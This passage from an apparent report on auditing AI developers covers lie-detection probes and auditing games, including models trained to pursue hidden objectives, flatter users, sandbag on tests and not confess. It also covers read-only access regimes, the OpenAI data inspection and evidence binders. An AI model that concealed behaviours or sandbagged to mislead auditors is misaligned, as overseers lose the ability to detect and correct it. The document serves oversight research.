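For Mistral, the extra transcripts more than made up for the missing layer, and for Gemma the two helped equally. Most of the hidden layer's average advantage comes from Qwen. A rule that set the necessary level of access based on tests of one of these models would be wrong for another.

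Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 might catch 70% of lies and wrongly flag 10% of honest replies. If one reply in a hundred is a lie, it would flag 70 lies and 990 honest replies out of every 10,000, so only about one alarm in fifteen would be correct.

The results were much worse for unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues took the probes trained on instructed lies and tested them on other kinds, including some in which a model denied knowing the answer to a question because the user had announced a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. When Llama lied by choosing a wrong answer to a question about dangerous knowledge, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

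More data often made this worse. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on new kinds of lie whenever the probe had access to hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probe partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, traces of which may remain in the model's activations. If so, some of the apparent advantage of looking inside the model comes from the design of the test. In practice, a model may deceive an examiner without any such instruction for the probe to detect.

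### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask investigators who do not know about it to find it. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores in training at the expense of what its developers wanted, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues recount that the team that failed had only API access, while a team with the weights and the training data succeeded. The game is good evidence that more access helps, but it does not separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

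Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison in February 2026. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses.

With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which used no internal values, raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a second AI model wrote many openings, and the target continued them as raw text, outside the usual chat format. The tools that read or altered activations did less well. One meant to make the target more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the target reported faults it did not have.

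On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. This is a poor result for white-box tools, though it may partly reflect the limits of the agent doing the investigating. In several cases a tool found the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. The best tool also needs more control over the model than a customer has in a chat window.

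*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during a test. One team trained some models to underperform and gave harmless models odd habits as decoys, and another team had to tell them apart. Methods that used only outputs failed against models that had learned to imitate a weaker model. Probes of the activations were more promising, but the decoys set off false alarms.

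Further training worked best. A single correct demonstration of a test task restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging. This may not matter to an examiner who wants to know what a model can do, but accusing somebody of concealment requires more evidence.

For much smaller models, queries can be enough. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to audit 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 clinical details. They had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a risk factor that worked in the wrong direction. The auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs using only queries.

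The auditor also wrote a formula to approximate each model. For the two neural networks that it examined both with and without the weights, the formula accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the model's output with the weights and 94.7% without them. But 60% of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check failed their test. Most of these were real irregularities too small to count, and some did not exist.

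### Is black-box access insufficient?

Casper and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on black-box access in January 2024, before any of these experiments. The experiments support some of their premises much better than others.

One premise is that nobody can try every possible input, so an examiner can find failures by querying a system but can't rule them out. This is plainly true of language models. If 3,000 random requests of one kind produce no failure, an examiner can be 95% confident that the system fails on fewer than one in a thousand requests of that kind, but has learned very little about other kinds. The premise is weaker for a stroke model with 25 input variables.

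Access to a model's internals does not guarantee that an auditor will find a hidden behavior. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. It usually succeeded when another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic.

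Casper and colleagues also object that black-box access hides the parts of a system, so an examiner cannot test a filter separately from the model. This is true when the examiner has only a customer's account, but a developer can solve much of the problem by letting the examiner switch the filters off. Charnock and colleagues include this in their lowest level of access.

The best-supported premise is that black-box results can mislead. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. In the cheating task, a developer could use an even cruder method, which the predictions alone did not reveal. The sandbagging game shows that a model can also be trained to mislead examiners.

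A language model's explanation of its own decision often differs from how it made that decision, and other black-box methods of explanation can confuse causes with coincidences. Liu and Yang show that an outsider can describe a small model very accurately from queries alone, but their auditor needed a median of 128 terms, and no formula of that length is likely to describe a large language model.

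The argument depends most on the premise that white-box methods find more. Casper and colleagues point to gradient-based attacks, the study of a model's internal concepts, and fine-tuning. The evidence for fine-tuning is good, at least against sandbagging, but the evidence for reading activations is mixed. Reading activations helped a great deal with familiar lies, much less reliably with unfamiliar ones, and only occasionally in AuditBench.

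Casper and colleagues hoped that white-box access could also give evidence that a flaw is absent. Suppose an examiner worries that a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to suit them. The reasoning is sound, but a given classifier may fail because it is too weak. Goyal and colleagues treat their own scores as a lower bound on what a better method could achieve, so one classifier's failure is fairly weak evidence that the activations lack the information.

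Casper and colleagues add that black-box tests give developers little help in repairing a flaw, though none of these experiments measured this. They also argue that examiners need outside-the-box access to trace a problem to its source, and the auditing game is consistent with that. Some questions can be answered only from the developer's files, so no experiment is needed to show that examiners need access to them.

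*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the system, works whatever the system's design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Cen and Alur also consider the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong if a developer can substitute answers or a model can behave differently in a test. Their paper and that of Casper and colleagues conflict less than the titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than black-box access, and Casper and colleagues formally conclude only that deeper access allows substantially more scrutiny.

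Current evidence indicates that black-box access is not enough when the developer or the model may be hiding something. It can be enough to measure how often a system does something, if the examiner has good reason to believe that the answers come from that system.

### What more data or compute can replace

Developers often resist deeper access to protect trade secrets, so it matters whether an examiner can use something else instead. Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", though they also suggest that deeper access could partly make up for a short evaluation. The experiments suggest that whether a substitute works depends on the question the examiner is trying to answer.

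An examiner can test a claim about a rate by collecting data, without access to the weights. Suppose an examiner sends 20,000 random requests and accepts the 99.9% claim if there are 12 failures or fewer. A system that fails once in a thousand requests would pass this test about 4% of the time, while one that fails once in two thousand would pass about 79% of the time. Word probabilities could reduce the number of requests needed, because they show how likely a failure was even when it did not happen.

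Computing power can also sometimes replace access. In AuditBench, the agent found more when a second model wrote many varied prompts, which takes computing time but doesn't require access to the activations. The gain nearly disappeared on the hardest models. In the lie-detection task, a larger probe was a poor substitute for access to a hidden layer.

For detecting lies, more transcripts may substitute for access to a hidden layer, depending on the model. An examiner of Mistral could have used 3,000 transcripts instead of a hidden layer and lost nothing, but an examiner of Qwen would have been worse off. Neither could have known this without first testing both options. The transcripts also need reliable labels, which are hard to get when nobody knows whether the model is lying.

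If an examiner sees only a model's predictions and the developer carefully replaces them, no number of queries will help. If the model has a hidden ability, asking more questions of the same kind may only produce more wrong answers, and permission to fine-tune the model is more useful. Queries also cannot recover results that the developer left out of its own test.

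## Read-only examination

An examiner has to look in a developer's files to find results that the developer left out of its own test. A developer that opens its files will usually offer read-only access, which lets the examiner inspect records or a system but not change them. This protects the developer from accidental changes and the examiner from being accused later of planting or spoiling evidence. But read-only access may or may not include permission to search the files, run software or take copies.

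### Five permissions

It is clearer to treat access as five separate permissions:

- **View:** look at an item that somebody has made available.
- **Search:** look through a collection using terms of the examiner's own choosing, and so find items that nobody has mentioned.
- **Run:** execute something, such as a script that counts the failures in a file, or the model itself.
- **Copy:** take away an item or part of one, including by photograph or detailed notes.
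- **Change:** add, alter or delete anything in the records or system under examination.

Access is read-only if the examiner cannot make changes. A developer can grant or withhold each of the other four permissions separately, so two examiners with "read-only access" may be able to do very different things.

In the case of the developer that removed 25 "ambiguous" failures from its refusal test, an auditor who can only view the final file sees a rate of 99.95% and no sign of the removals. An auditor who can also search staff messages for the word "ambiguous" may discover them. An auditor with permission to run software can recalculate the rate or send the 25 requests again, and one with permission to copy can have a colleague check the result.

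The table shows which of these permissions an auditor typically has under four common arrangements. A contract or statute can change most of them.

| Arrangement | View | Search | Run | Copy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document portal, a website where the developer posts records | Whatever the developer uploads | Often | Rarely | Downloads, if the developer allows them | No |
| Live remote viewing | Whatever staff display | Only by asking staff | Staff run tests on request | Recordings or written results | No |
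| Secured room or computer | Whole collections, if the developer loads them | Yes, with approved tools | Sometimes, including the examiner's own programs | Notes, within limits | Only the examiner's own workspace |
| Supervised work on site | Records, equipment and people at work | Usually with help from staff | Usually by staff | Depends on the examiner's legal powers | No |

An auditor working on site may still have limited access. The Illinois act lets a developer prevent copying by bringing the auditor on site.

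### Ofcom's power to watch an algorithm

The *Online Safety Act 2023*, which covers services such as social networks, gives Ofcom, the British communications regulator, a power to examine systems on a read-only basis. Ofcom can require a company to let an authorised person "view remotely" how its systems, features and algorithms operate in real time. It can also require the company to perform a test and let that person watch the results appear. Ofcom's use of the power must be proportionate to what it will do with the information.

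Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* describes a fairly modest procedure. Ofcom normally sends a draft notice first, so that the company can comment on the technical details. The final notice must give at least seven days' warning. Ofcom expects that sharing a screen over a video call will usually be enough for the test. The company's employees perform it while Ofcom's staff watch and talk to them. Ofcom cannot control the service directly or alter any part of it, and it cannot make infrastructure companies create ways around encryption. It may record the session if that is necessary and proportionate, and will probably also require the results in writing.

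In terms of the five permissions, Ofcom can view and can have tests run on its behalf. This protects the service from Ofcom's mistakes but does less to stop a company from staging the demonstration. Staff with a week's notice could adjust a filter before the call and change it back afterwards.

Ofcom has some defences against this. It sets the parameters of the test and can supply the test data, which it may protect with a password. If it withheld the password until the call began, staff could not tune the system to the questions. It can also order a repeat test later, for example to check whether a repair worked.

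Ofcom expects to use a company's test environment where there is one, because a test on the live service might slow it down for users. But a result from the test environment supports a claim about the live service only if the two have the same settings, which Ofcom would have to check separately.

With seven days' notice, Ofcom staff can also enter a company's business premises in the UK, inspect documents and equipment, demand explanations and take copies. If they suspect a violation and meet certain other conditions, they can obtain a warrant, arrive unannounced and seize what they need. Unlike these powers, remote viewing works on a company with no premises in the UK.

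Ofcom added detail to the guidance about tests, remote viewing and the security of companies' systems after respondents raised concerns, according to its *Statement* (2025). The power remains largely untried. In May 2026, Ofcom was examining whether to use it on the feeds that Meta, TikTok and YouTube show to children, according to its *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026). It had already obtained written answers from all three companies. Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* advised companies that Ofcom might start taking this "intrusive" step, and quoted the regulator's plan to observe algorithms, moderation systems and age checks in real time.

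### Remote assessments by the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much more experience of examining companies remotely. It began remote regulatory assessments during the COVID-19 pandemic, when its investigators could not travel to factories, and continued them afterwards. Its current guidance, *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025), does not bind the agency or the public.

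Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) explains that a remote regulatory assessment can consist of a request for records, read-only access to certain databases, or a live session with video and screen sharing. Some assessments are mandatory. The FDA can demand records from makers of drugs and medical devices and from sites that take part in clinical research, before or instead of an inspection. It can also demand certain records from food importers.

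Other assessments are voluntary, and the FDA does not intend to punish a company merely for declining one. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Final Guidance Addressing Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) adds that a company that agrees to one should provide the records within a reasonable time. The FDA generally does not record live sessions and will tell the company if it decides to.

Under FDA's draft guidance *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2024), the agency may ask a firm for read-only access to a database, or it may ask the firm's staff to walk it through the database or to run queries and send the output. An investigator with direct access can follow a suspicion from one record to the next without revealing it to the firm. When staff run the queries, the investigator has to tell them what to look for and trust that they returned everything they found.

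The FDA says a remote assessment is not an inspection, a term that generally means its officers physically enter a site. For a remote assessment, it does not issue the usual notice of inspection or form listing what investigators observed. Otherwise, the two are alike. The agency may hold a closing meeting and present written observations, and it encourages a response to them within 15 business days. It usually also writes a report.

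The main difference from an in-person inspection is that remote findings carry less weight by themselves. Under the draft, which Ropes & Gray consider largely the same as the final version, the FDA would confirm a remote observation in any later inspection before putting it on the inspection form. It could also end a session and send inspectors if the video did not allow a sufficient examination. Remote findings can still support a warning letter or court action, so the agency evidently regards them as evidence, but it prefers to check them in person when it can.

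Ofcom and the FDA both rely on the company to operate its own equipment, and both must announce a remote session in advance. But the FDA can examine databases that a factory has kept for its own purposes over several years, which are harder to stage than a demonstration. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the FDA's assessments work because, as Ropes & Gray point out, the agency does not publish how many it conducts or what it most often finds.

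### The search of OpenAI's training data

Perhaps the best-documented inspection of an AI developer's private data came from a copyright dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train their models. The Daily News and seven other newspapers brought a similar case in April 2024. To prove copying, the newspapers wanted to find their articles in the training data, which OpenAI treated as highly confidential.

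In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it in California filed a protocol with the court for inspecting OpenAI's training data. The protocol put the data on a secured computer with no internet connection, in a secured room. Inspectors had to sign a confidentiality agreement and a visitors' log, and they could not bring in phones, cameras or their own computers. They could take notes by hand or on a computer that OpenAI provided, but they could not copy any training data into the notes.

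When a rule bars inspectors from taking a file's text away, the file's name and location become important evidence, because inspectors can still write them down.

The newspapers searched in a controlled environment that the lawyers called "the sandbox". OpenAI gave them two virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a larger one. The newspapers' experts ran their own programs and stored the results on these machines. The newspapers' lawyers told the court that the team had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of November.

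On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines, according to a letter the newspapers' lawyers sent to the court on 20 November. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the folder structure or the original file names. The lawyers wrote that they could not use the recovered files to show where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles in its models, and that their team would have to repeat a week's work. They added that they had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional.

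OpenAI gave a different account in its reply two days later. It wrote that the newspapers had asked for a configuration change to one machine, and that making the change removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant only for temporary storage. OpenAI saw no reason to think that any files had been lost.

The two accounts differ on who was at fault and how much it mattered, but in both, file names and folders disappeared while OpenAI's staff were working on the machine. Neither side suggested in its letter that the training data had changed. The restrictions had protected the developer's data, but nothing comparable protected the examiners' work. Examiners who can search need somewhere to keep the results, and these examiners used storage that belonged to the opposing party.

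The newspapers also argued that OpenAI was best placed to search its own data with its own tools. That might well have been faster, but the newspapers would have had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the search was thorough unless they could check a sample themselves.

### What a sound portal needs

A portal can avoid most of these problems at a modest cost. Suppose the developer in the refusal example builds one for its auditor.

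Everyone who uses the portal, including the developer's own administrators, should have a named account. If people share a login, nobody can tell from the logs which auditor read a document or which administrator deleted a folder.

The auditor should work from a read-only snapshot of the records, made before the first search, with a hash of each file so that both sides can detect later changes. Live records might change between visits, but a page cited from the snapshot will still be the same next month. The auditor should also have read-only access to the live system to check for changes since the snapshot, such as a different output filter threshold. Otherwise, the auditor might approve settings that the developer had already abandoned.

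Search should cover whole collections, such as every result from the refusal test and every message in the channels where staff discussed it. If a portal contains only documents the developer has selected, an auditor may find nothing unexpected, even with an excellent search function. The auditor also needs to know what the search misses, since scanned pages, images and encrypted attachments often do not appear in the results.

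The developer and the auditor should each hold a log of every session that records the account, the time, and the items opened and exported. The developer can use it to find out whether a secret has leaked through the portal. The auditor can use it to show that the developer made a document available only on the last day, or that a file present on Monday was gone by Thursday. If only the developer holds the log, an auditor in a dispute with the developer has to ask the developer for the evidence.

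The auditor should be able to mark an item for export and receive a decision within a fixed time, perhaps two working days. Someone outside the team under examination should make the decision and give a reason for any refusal. The auditor's notes and scripts should be on storage that the developer's staff cannot erase, or at least have a backup that the auditor controls.

The portal also needs a way to request missing items, with a number and a deadline for each request. The developer could answer that it has supplied the item, is withholding it for a stated reason, or cannot find it. Ofcom asks companies that lack some of the information in a formal request to explain why and to describe the searches they made. The portal should require the same, because a developer's statement that it has no such file is weak evidence unless it has searched for one.

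### Hard cases

Sending a prompt to a model may not be read-only, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. The service might save the conversation, update its memory of the user or add the exchange to data for later training. If the model is an agent with access to email, a careless prompt could cause it to email a real customer.

Prompting a system therefore uses the permission to run it. Prompting is also read-only if the developer turns off memory and training on the conversation, and replaces any tools with harmless imitations. However, an agent may behave differently if it can tell that its tools are fake. A new entry in an access log need not count as a change if everyone expects it and the log is not itself the evidence.

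Altering activations in a copy of the model is harder to classify. An examiner might suppress some of them to see whether this exposes something that the model's normal outputs conceal. The alteration disappears when the calculation ends. Fine-tuning goes further because it leaves the copy with different weights, though neither method changes the original model.

An access agreement should specify what must stay unchanged. Access can be read-only for the original weights and the live product while the examiner is free to change a disposable copy. If an agreement promises "read-only access to the model" without mentioning copies, the developer could use the phrase to refuse fine-tuning, which was the most effective way of exposing hidden abilities in the sandbagging experiment. The European Commission avoids this problem by listing what it may do, including modifying a system's state during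 an interaction.

Access still meets the definition of read-only if the developer watches the examiner's searches, because the examiner has changed nothing. But an examiner who searches for "nerve agent", then "ambiguous", then the name of one engineer has largely revealed a theory. Staff who see those terms can prepare an explanation, warn the engineer or alter records that are not yet in the snapshot.

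This conflicts with the shared log, because a complete record of the session includes the search terms. One solution is to split the log. The developer would see immediately which account was active and what it exported, while the search terms and the list of opened items would go into an encrypted file. Both sides would hold a copy so that neither could change the record unnoticed, but only the examiner could open the file until the work is finished.

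Encryption helps only if the searches run where the developer's administrators cannot observe them, such as on equipment controlled by the examiner or a trusted third party. Otherwise, the examiner can hide a line of inquiry among broader searches, but this takes longer and probably works less well against an attentive observer. Taking the snapshot first is simpler and keeps the developer from tidying up the records before they are examined, though the developer can still prepare an explanation.

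### Is read-only access enough for a compliance review?

A compliance review compares what a company did with what a rule required. The case for read-only access is that such a review mainly concerns past events, and an auditor can learn whether a committee approved a system's release without altering the system. An auditor who could change the records would weaken them as evidence, since the developer could blame any awkward entry on the auditor. Developers are also likely to grant broader access if they know auditors cannot damage their systems. The FDA's practice offers some support for read-only access, because the agency uses remote assessments to verify repairs and sometimes to help it approve a product without an inspection.

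However, neither regulator relies on remote examination alone. Both can enter premises, which suggests that they expect some companies' records or demonstrations to be untrustworthy. A factory can send impeccable records of a cleaning procedure that its workers ignore. Similarly, a developer's files might show that a filter was on while the live service ran without it. Some rules also concern what a model can do, and an examiner who suspects a hidden ability may need to fine-tune a copy of the model to test for it.

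Much of this disagreement is about the other four permissions. An auditor who can only view selected documents will miss most deliberate omissions, even with permission to edit those documents. Permission to search would help more. For an Illinois audit, which checks whether a developer followed its own published framework, read-only access with thorough search, interviews and some right to copy should usually be enough. To check the claim that the deployed assistant refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests, an auditor also needs permission to run the assistant with the filters and settings that real users get.

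## The evidence binder

An auditor may read thousands of files and run a few tests, but the conclusion will rest on a small part of that material. An evidence binder is an indexed, versioned collection of the records in that part, and it ties each claim to its evidence. A second examiner should be able to start from the claim "the assistant refuses at least 99.9% of these requests" and find the responses used to calculate the figure without asking anyone where to look. The developer can compile the first version, and the examiner can then add the results of any independent tests.

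### Documents that resemble a binder

Technical documentation describes a system and how its developer built and tested it. Its chapters usually follow the structure of the system, covering architecture, data and monitoring, so a reader checking one claim has to search several of them. A model card is a short summary, usually public, of a model's intended uses, test results and limitations.

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written them for decades. In an AI developer's safety case, the refusal rate would be one premise among several. The developer might argue that the remaining risk is acceptable because the assistant almost never helps with nerve agents and monitoring catches most people who keep trying. A binder holds the kind of evidence this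 argument needs. It does not have to argue for anything, and it should include evidence against the claim that the system is acceptably safe.

A data room is a place, usually a website, where the seller of a company puts documents for possible buyers to inspect. A developer's document portal is similar. It may contain every file an auditor needs, along with 40,000 others and no indication of which ones matter. A binder can be included in a data room to provide an index.

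### Tests of audit evidence

Financial auditing has the best-developed tests of evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1105* requires auditors to obtain sufficient and appropriate evidence, where "appropriate" means relevant and reliable.

Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better. But an auditor cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type, so ten slides that repeat the 99.9% figure support it no better than one slide does.

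Relevance is the connection between the evidence and the claim. It depends on whether a procedure tests the claim directly, when the auditor carries it out, how detailed the information is, and the likely direction of error. A developer has a motive to overstate its refusal rate, so the auditor should read answers it scored as refusals. Rereading the answers scored as failures would reveal only scoring that was too harsh.

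The reliability of evidence depends on its source and how the auditor obtained it. The PCAOB generally prefers knowledgeable sources outside the company to internal ones, evidence the auditor obtains directly to evidence obtained through someone else, and originals to copies. It also considers a company's own information more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.

These rules partly explain why a raw record from an independent source outranks a summary by the party under examination. The independent source has less to gain from a particular result. A summary also reflects its author's decisions, such as which failures to leave out, and an examiner can revisit those decisions only with the raw record.

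An outside evaluator's own recording of the assistant's answers is therefore near the top of the order, and a slide from the developer's product team is near the bottom. It is harder to rank a developer's full test logs, which are raw but not independent, against a two-page letter from an outside evaluator, which is independent but only a summary. It is best to get both, because the PCAOB requires the auditor to investigate if evidence from two sources conflicts. The order also doesn't account for relevance, since even a perfect independent record of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

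An auditor can still use a company's own data, but must test either the data's accuracy and completeness or the controls over them. The data must also be detailed enough for the purpose. A newer rule, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, covers electronic information that the company receives from outside and passes to the auditor (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor must find out how the company received and stored the information, then either check whether the company modified it or test the controls over its handling. A developer could also alter an evaluator's report before forwarding it to its auditor, but the auditor can often solve this problem by asking the evaluator for a copy.

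Several other rules carry over well to AI. Staff interviews alone are never enough to show that a control works. Watching a procedure shows only how people perform it at that moment, and being watched may change how they do it. An auditor may pick out items that look suspicious, but cannot extrapolate the result to the rest. For example, if an assistant fails on 4 of the 200 nastiest requests an auditor can devise, its failure rate on ordinary dangerous requests is not necessarily 2%.

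### What existing regimes ask for

Nobody yet requires an AI developer to produce a binder in the full sense, but several regimes require parts of one.

In the EU, developers of high-risk systems will have to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11*. The documentation must include at least the elements listed in Annex IV, which smaller companies may give in a simplified form.

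The European Commission's *Annex IV* has nine headings, from the system's purpose and version to the plan for monitoring it after release. The developer must explain why its performance metrics suit the system, which is useful because a refusal rate can be accurate and still be the wrong thing to measure. Examiners will probably get the most value from the requirement for "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". "All" should cover reports on tests that went badly. But the annex does not define a test log, so a developer could argue that one line per run, with a date and a final score, is enough.

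For the most capable general-purpose models, the main document is the Model Report in the EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The code is voluntary, and providers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A developer that signs the code promises to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may redact the report only if national security law requires it.

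Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the report must describe the model's versions, its system prompt, and the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. Much like a safety case, it must justify the developer's judgement that the risks are acceptable and name conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include all evaluation results that bear on the risks, with the method and scoring. For its most capable models, a signatory must generally update the report at least every six months, with a version number and a log of changes.

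The Model Report includes only a little raw evidence. The developer must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If an evaluation contains 10,000 requests and 30 failures, as in the refusal example, five random samples have about a 1.5% chance of including a failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,000 samples. The AI Office can ask for more, and the developer must then provide a "sufficiently large number", so the five samples are most useful as a starting point for further questions.

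Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions, but they need not store these records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. This saves work, but it also means that staff may assemble the record of a decision after they know someone doubts it.

The NAIC, the national association of American insurance regulators, took a different approach by drawing up questions that state regulators can use when an insurer relies on AI to price policies, decide claims or do other work. The questions began as the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and became the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement during 2026, as NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records.

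Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, joined a pilot planned for March to September 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. Most picked between one and ten insurers, and two wrote to more than ten, according to meeting records from NAIC (2026). The August minutes of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) show that some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reported that the regulators intended to consider version 7.0 for adoption at their autumn meeting.

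NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* has four exhibits. Exhibit A covers the number of AI systems the insurer has, Exhibit B governance, Exhibit C high-risk models, and Exhibit D data. In Exhibit C, the insurer gives each model's version number and the date of its last test. It is also asked to "discuss" how it tests the model, which it can do fully without providing any test results. The insurer also sets the criteria for high risk.

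The pilot led to one change worth copying in any evidence binder. According to the summary of changes to NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, regulators now ask for a document name and page number beside each answer in the governance checklist, so that they can connect the answer to the document. They also ask explicitly for an inventory of models, which makes it harder for an insurer to leave out a model by classifying it as low-risk.

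ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An outside certification body first reviews the organisation's documents, then checks whether its practice matches them. It normally returns every year and repeats the full audit every three years. The auditors look at policies, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, and records of what went wrong and how the organisation corrected it. They may sample test records, but the organisation largely decides what its tests must show. A certificate therefore supports the claim that a developer has an orderly process for testing refusals, but not the claim that its system achieves a particular refusal rate.

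| Part of a binder | Annex IV | Model Report | Insurance supplement | ISO/IEC 42001 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Yes, and its relation to earlier versions | Yes, with the system prompt | Model name and version number | Scope of the management system |
| Test methods | Yes | Yes, including scoring | A description | Whatever the organisation has defined |
| Raw test records | Test logs, undefined | Five or more random samples per evaluation | No | A sample of existing records |
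| Limits and failures | Foreseeable unintended outcomes | Uncertainties, and limits of the safeguards | Model limitations | Departures from requirements |
| Incidents | Only the monitoring plan | Mostly in separate reports | Past regulatory actions | Corrective actions |
| Decisions | Design trade-offs and signed test reports | How the developer decided to proceed | Who is responsible for what | Management reviews |
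| Index from claims to evidence | No | No | Document and page, for governance only | List of controls, with reasons for exclusions |
| List of missing evidence | No | No | No | No |
| Manifest with hashes | No | No | No | No |

All four identify what is being examined and include some account of testing and of what can go wrong. None requires the developer to list what is missing, although an examiner who doesn't know about a gap can easily mistake it for a clean result.

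### A structure that works

The binder below has eleven parts. The example is a new test in which the refusal assistant's developer sent it 3,000 requests for help with making a nerve agent and reported no failures.

| Part | What it holds | In the refusal binder |
|---|---|---|
| Scope statement | The question, the criteria, the period and the exclusions | Requests about nerve agents, in English, in the public chat product |
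| System and version identifiers | Exactly what the developer tested | Model, system prompt, filter settings and test date |
| List of claims | Each claim in a form that evidence could refute | "Fails on no more than 0.1% of such requests, at 95% confidence" |
| Claim-to-evidence index | For each claim, the items for and against it | Answers, scores and one disputed answer |
| Raw test records | Inputs and outputs in full | 3,000 requests and 3,000 answers |
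| Methods and code | How the developer chose, ran and scored the tests | Sampling plan, scoring rule and grading program |
| Known failures | Failures from any source | 50 harmful answers from earlier versions |
| Incidents | Harmful or nearly harmful events in real use | A user who got past the filter in August |
| Decisions and approvals | Who decided what, when and why | The change to one score; approval of the release |
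| Gaps | What is missing, and the reason | No requests in other languages; no long conversations |
| Manifest | Every item, with its source, date, version and hash | Seven entries, shown below, and the rest |

The list of claims takes more thought than the other parts. A claim such as "Refuses 99.9% of the time" needs a confidence level as well as definitions of its terms. It also helps to split it into the smaller claims it depends on, each with its own line in the index: that the test requests resemble real ones, that the grading program recognises a failure, and that the test includes every run. An auditor might find good evidence for two of these and none for the third.

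The index should list contradicting items next to supporting ones. The PCAOB defines audit evidence to include information that contradicts management's assertions, and that information is hard to find if a developer files it under "miscellaneous".

The manifest lists every item in the binder, including superseded versions. If someone corrects a file, the new version gets its own entry and the old one stays.

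| Item | Contents | Source | Date | Version | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Sampling plan | Evaluation team | 2 November | 1 | 7c1e |
| E2 | 3,000 requests | Outside contractor | 4 November | 1 | b09d |
| E3 | 3,000 full answers, with times | Test server | 5 November | 1 | 41fa |
| E4a | Score for each answer | Grading program | 5 November | 1 | e6d2 |
| E4b | Score for each answer | Evaluation team | 9 November | 2 | 0a97 |
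| E5 | Scoring rule and grading program | Code repository | 3 November | 3 | 95c8 |
| E6 | List of all runs started | Test server | 9 November | 1 | d3b4 |

### Recomputing the figure

The reported result is no failures in 3,000 requests. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate on such requests is *p*, and each request is an independent trial. The chance of no failures in *n* requests is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because a system with a higher failure rate would have no failures less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* for large *n* because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 requests the bound is about 0.1%, just enough to support the claim.

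To check this, the examiner matches the requests in E2 with the answers in E3, confirms that there are 3,000 distinct pairs, counts the failures in E4b and divides 3 by 3,000. The PCAOB calls a check of the arithmetic "recalculation". The examiner can also reapply the scoring rule to the answers or resend the requests to the assistant. Both are "reperformance", in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure that the company's staff performed. Reperformance takes longer and can catch many more errors.

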